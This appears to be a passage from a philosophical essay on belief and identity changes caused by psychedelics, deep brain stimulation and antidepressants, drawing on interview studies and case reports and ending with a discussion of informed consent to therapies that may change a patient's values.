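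Cal's story is the closest to the drugged coffee. At a party, Cal smoked cannabis without knowing that it contained DMT. Cal had been considering becoming a rabbi but became a Wiccan priestess instead, and thought part of the reason was that no higher power had come to help at a desperate moment. That bears on whether a protective God exists, and people have lost their faith over it without any drug. The DMT caused the ordeal, and Cal drew a conclusion from it. People often misidentify what changed their minds, so Cal might be wrong about this, but the explanation is at least the kind of thing that can be a reason.

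Some interviewees revised their new beliefs. Two moved towards a more sceptical, scientific view as a way out of their crisis. Max, who had been terrified by a psilocybin trip, decided that it had shown him his own state of mind rather than an objective truth about the universe, and this steadied him. It's hard to tell whether he reconsidered because the evidence was poor or because the thought was unbearable. None of these studies tested how people responded to arguments against their new beliefs. Timmermann's participants became more fatalistic for a few weeks and then mostly reverted, but the belief may have faded without their reconsidering it.

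People who still agree with a statement six months later endorse it as true, but the surveys of metaphysical belief didn't measure whether they were glad to have been changed. Ten of Argyri's interviewees said they were content with how they had absorbed the experience, while Elijah missed the person he used to be. In *The phenomenology of psilocybin's experience mediates subsequent persistent psychological effects*, a placebo-controlled study, 13 of 39 participants ranked psilocybin among the five most meaningful experiences of their lives. But someone can treasure an experience and still reject what it seemed to reveal, as Max might have done if his trip had been pleasant.

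### Electrodes and antidepressants

Researchers have mostly asked patients with brain implants about their sense of self, and seldom about their beliefs. Michael Schüpbach and colleagues (2006), in *Neurosurgery in Parkinson Disease*, interviewed 29 patients before deep brain stimulation and again 18 to 24 months later. Their movement had improved a great deal, but 19 described feeling strange or unfamiliar to themselves, and one said he felt like a machine. Sanneke de Haan and colleagues (2017), in *Becoming more oneself?*, interviewed 18 people who had the treatment for obsessive-compulsive disorder, some of whom felt they had become more themselves. The difference may lie in the illnesses, since obsessions already feel foreign to many who have them. Both studies are too small to show how common either feeling is. In 2018, Frederic Gilbert and colleagues reviewed more than 1,500 articles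 and found very little first-hand evidence for the changes in personality and identity that ethicists discuss.

These patients can explain the change in one sense, because they know about the electrodes. Doctors can also turn the stimulation off, which is an unusual way to find out what sustains an attitude. Mariska Mantione and colleagues (2014) described a man who developed a passion for Johnny Cash's music while receiving stimulation for obsessive-compulsive disorder. Whenever the stimulator ran down, he went back to his old favourites. If someone's moral conviction came and went in the same way, she would have strong evidence that her reasons weren't supporting it. The interview studies did not test moral convictions in this way.

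Switching the device off also lets a patient judge its effects while free of them. Albert Leentjens and colleagues (2004) reported the case of a 62-year-old Dutch man whose stimulator relieved severe Parkinson's disease but made him manic. His doctors turned it off and, once he was competent to decide, asked whether he would rather be bedridden and clear-headed or mobile and manic in a psychiatric hospital. He chose the hospital. His choice counts for more than Nora's approval of her new belief, because the stimulation wasn't affecting his judgment when he chose. But he endorsed the treatment as a whole, and might have rejected much of what he thought while manic.

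For antidepressants, the numbers are larger but the method is weaker. John Read and colleagues (2014) surveyed 1,829 New Zealanders online who had been prescribed the drugs within the past five years. Asked about 20 possible adverse effects, 52 per cent reported feeling "not like myself" and 60 per cent felt emotionally numb. People with complaints may have been keener to respond, and depression itself can make people feel unlike themselves. A list of adverse effects also leaves little room for patients to report feeling *more* like themselves. Peter Kramer, who treated Sam, had one such patient, Tess, who felt she was no longer herself when she came off Prozac. Cases like hers show that this happens, but not how often.

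Respondents to Read's survey did not have to say which beliefs had changed, whether they could still revise them, or whether they approved of them. Continuing to take the pills is weak evidence of approval, since a patient may simply be afraid of becoming depressed again. Researchers have rarely asked patients on antidepressants about particular beliefs. They did so in Timmermann's trial, where the escitalopram group's beliefs about the nature of reality didn't detectably change.

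### Consent to a change of outlook

Jacobs argues that patients can't give fully informed consent to psychedelic therapy, drawing on the philosopher L. A. Paul's idea of a *transformative experience*. Such an experience teaches people something they could learn only by having it, and it may change what they care about. Having a first child is an ordinary example, and Paul also imagines being offered the chance to become a vampire. Someone who loves sunbathing can't work out beforehand how good a vampire's life would be for her, because she would judge it by different standards afterwards.

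According to Jacobs, medical consent gives the doctor permission and helps the patient choose a treatment that fits her own values. Doctors can secure the permission through better preparation, such as warning a patient that she may become more spiritual or arranging for her to talk to people who have had the therapy. But if the treatment may change her values, she can't fully judge in advance whether it fits them. In one trial of psilocybin for smokers, participants had smoked for decades and tried to quit an average of seven times. Those who succeeded often described quitting as one of the least important results.

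Patients often accept uncertainty, but Jacobs argues that a patient facing ordinary surgery can at least picture the possible outcomes and ask how much she would mind each one. This seems right, but the problem depends on how large the change is. An early pooled analysis of psilocybin studies found that 18 per cent of participants thought their values had changed for the better and 5 per cent for the worse. A patient who hears those figures knows that most participants kept roughly the same values, and she may reasonably care more about her depression.

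The Nora who knowingly took the drug was better informed than these patients in one respect, because she knew which belief she would get, while they know only that their outlook might change. Most of them, though, aren't trying to acquire a belief. If suggestion causes much of the change, they also need to know what their therapists believe and which beliefs the music and decorations in the room are likely to encourage. Timmermann and colleagues think researchers and therapists may have a duty to mention possible changes of belief when they ask for consent. Nayak and colleagues think worries about conversion may be exaggerated but still want patients to be told it is possible.

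UCSF's *Ethics of Psychedelic-Assisted Therapy* proposes that therapists encourage *epistemic humility*, the view that people always interpret the world and can't be sure of any metaphysical position. Therapists then wouldn't have to judge whether a patient really met God. But this approach isn't neutral, because the therapist is telling a patient who is certain she met God that she can't be certain, and she may hear this when she is unusually open to suggestion. It would be better to discuss the idea with her before she takes the drug, while she can still dispute it.
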